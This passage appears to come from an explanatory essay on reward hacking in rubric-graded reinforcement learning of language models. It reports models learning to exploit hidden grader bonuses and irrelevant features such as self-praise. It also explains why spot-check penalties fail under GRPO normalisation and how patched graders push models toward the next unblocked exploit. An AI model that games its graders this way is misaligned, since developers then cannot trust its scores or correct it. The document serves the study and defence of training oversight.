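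A late grader also loses some independence each time somebody uses it. If a developer keeps whichever of twenty versions the stronger grader scores highest, that score is probably too high, which is another case of the winner's curse.

### Hidden criteria and penalties

A simple economic model shows when uncertainty about the criteria deters gaming. A contractor has ten hours to divide between a roof and some wiring, and the client needs both. After the work is done, an inspector tosses a coin to choose which one to check. The contractor is paid for the hours spent on that part, at a rate of 1.2 per hour for the roof or 1 per hour for the wiring.

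Working only on the roof pays either 12 or nothing, an average of 6. Splitting the time evenly between the roof and the wiring pays 6 or 5, an average of 5.5. A contractor who cares only about the average will ignore the wiring, even though the inspector might check it, but one who dislikes risk will probably split the time.

A pass mark changes this. If the job pays 10 when the inspected part has had at least four hours of work and nothing otherwise, the even split always earns 10 and the all-roof plan averages 5. So hidden criteria work when the agent dislikes risk or when failing any one criterion carries a large penalty. But they also make a contractor's pay depend on the coin toss even when there is a good reason to spend nine hours on the roof.

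Training is more like the case of the contractor who cares only about averages. Yang and colleagues' method drops a random share *f* of the rubric's criteria at every step. If an answer's lead over its group is the sum of contributions *aₖ* from the separate criteria, dropping each one independently gives

average lead = (1 − *f*) Σ *aₖ*, variance = *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *aₖ*².

Dropping criteria at random shrinks every answer's average score by the same factor. GRPO's adjustment cancels this, so the incentives are unchanged on average, but the variance depends on how an answer's points are spread across criteria. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6, one because of a single criterion worth 6 and the other because of six criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 3, but the standard deviation is 3 for the single-criterion lead and about 1.2 for the other.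 Yang and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that this noise slows down tricks aimed at a single criterion.

Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Quality still fell after its peak, though on science questions it fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. Dropping 60% made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Repeated criteria also weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing, dropping half at random removes all three only one time in eight, so the researchers got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

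Keeping a grading criterion secret doesn't reliably stop a model from exploiting it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) secretly gave answers a reward bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, between training steps 68 and 478. It tended to do so sooner when good answers already had the feature more often than bad ones. A model trained on health questions with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

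Legal deterrence also depends on penalties, so a developer might hope to combine a cheap grader with rare checks and large fines. Suppose an exploit earns 1 when nobody checks it, and a stronger grader checks 5% of answers and always catches it. Any fine above 19 then makes the exploit unprofitable on a simple average. Claude Sonnet costs about 20 times as much as gpt-4o-mini, so using it for these checks would roughly double the cost of grading with gpt-4o-mini alone.

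GRPO undoes most of this, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the other seven answers to a hard question score zero, an exploit gets an adjusted score of 2.47 when it goes unchecked. When it is caught, it gets −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000, since a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion. With 5% of exploits caught, the average is 0.95 × 2.47 − 0.05 × 2.47, or about 2.2, so training reinforces the exploit. To prevent this, the checks would have to catch it at least half the time, or the developer would have to remove the division. Without the division, large penalties would count in full, including those that the stronger grader imposes on honest answers by mistake.

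### Asking about purpose

A court can ask why a taxpayer took a step, but a grader usually receives only the finished answer. Developers could test the bank-transfer agent by running it with and without its limit, but how to test whether a medical answer is long for the patient's benefit is much less obvious.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a simpler approach that resembles an anti-abuse rule. Its full method groups the criteria and ends each group with a failure clause. For example, an answer that delays urgent care fails the group, whatever else it contains. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer barely changed the ordinary reward but cut the reward with failure clauses by 5.8 points. After training, the model scored 36.8 for appropriateness with the clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Another limitation is that a language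 model writes the clauses before training, so they can cover only the abuses it predicts.

### Revising the grader

Developers can revise a grader much faster than a court can revise a doctrine. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that retrained graders became highly resistant to the empty answers that had fooled earlier ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair defects in a rubric before training starts.

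A patch can also lead the model to exploit another gap, which is the nearest unblocked strategy again. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four runs by blocking one string with a fixed rule. In three of the runs, their exposure scores correctly predicted which remaining string the model would exploit first. The audit needs about 4,000 sampled answers, roughly 5% of what one training run produces, but it covers only the patterns that somebody has thought to list.

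Courts can also apply a new reading to past conduct, as when Liberty Global lost a deduction it had claimed years earlier. Correcting a grader, however, doesn't by itself remove what a model learned from the old one. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes errors about one particular answer, which have no effect beyond the training questions, from errors about an answer's form, which spread to other questions. To undo the effects of the second kind, a developer may have to retrain with the corrected grader, starting from a version of the model saved before the exploitation began.
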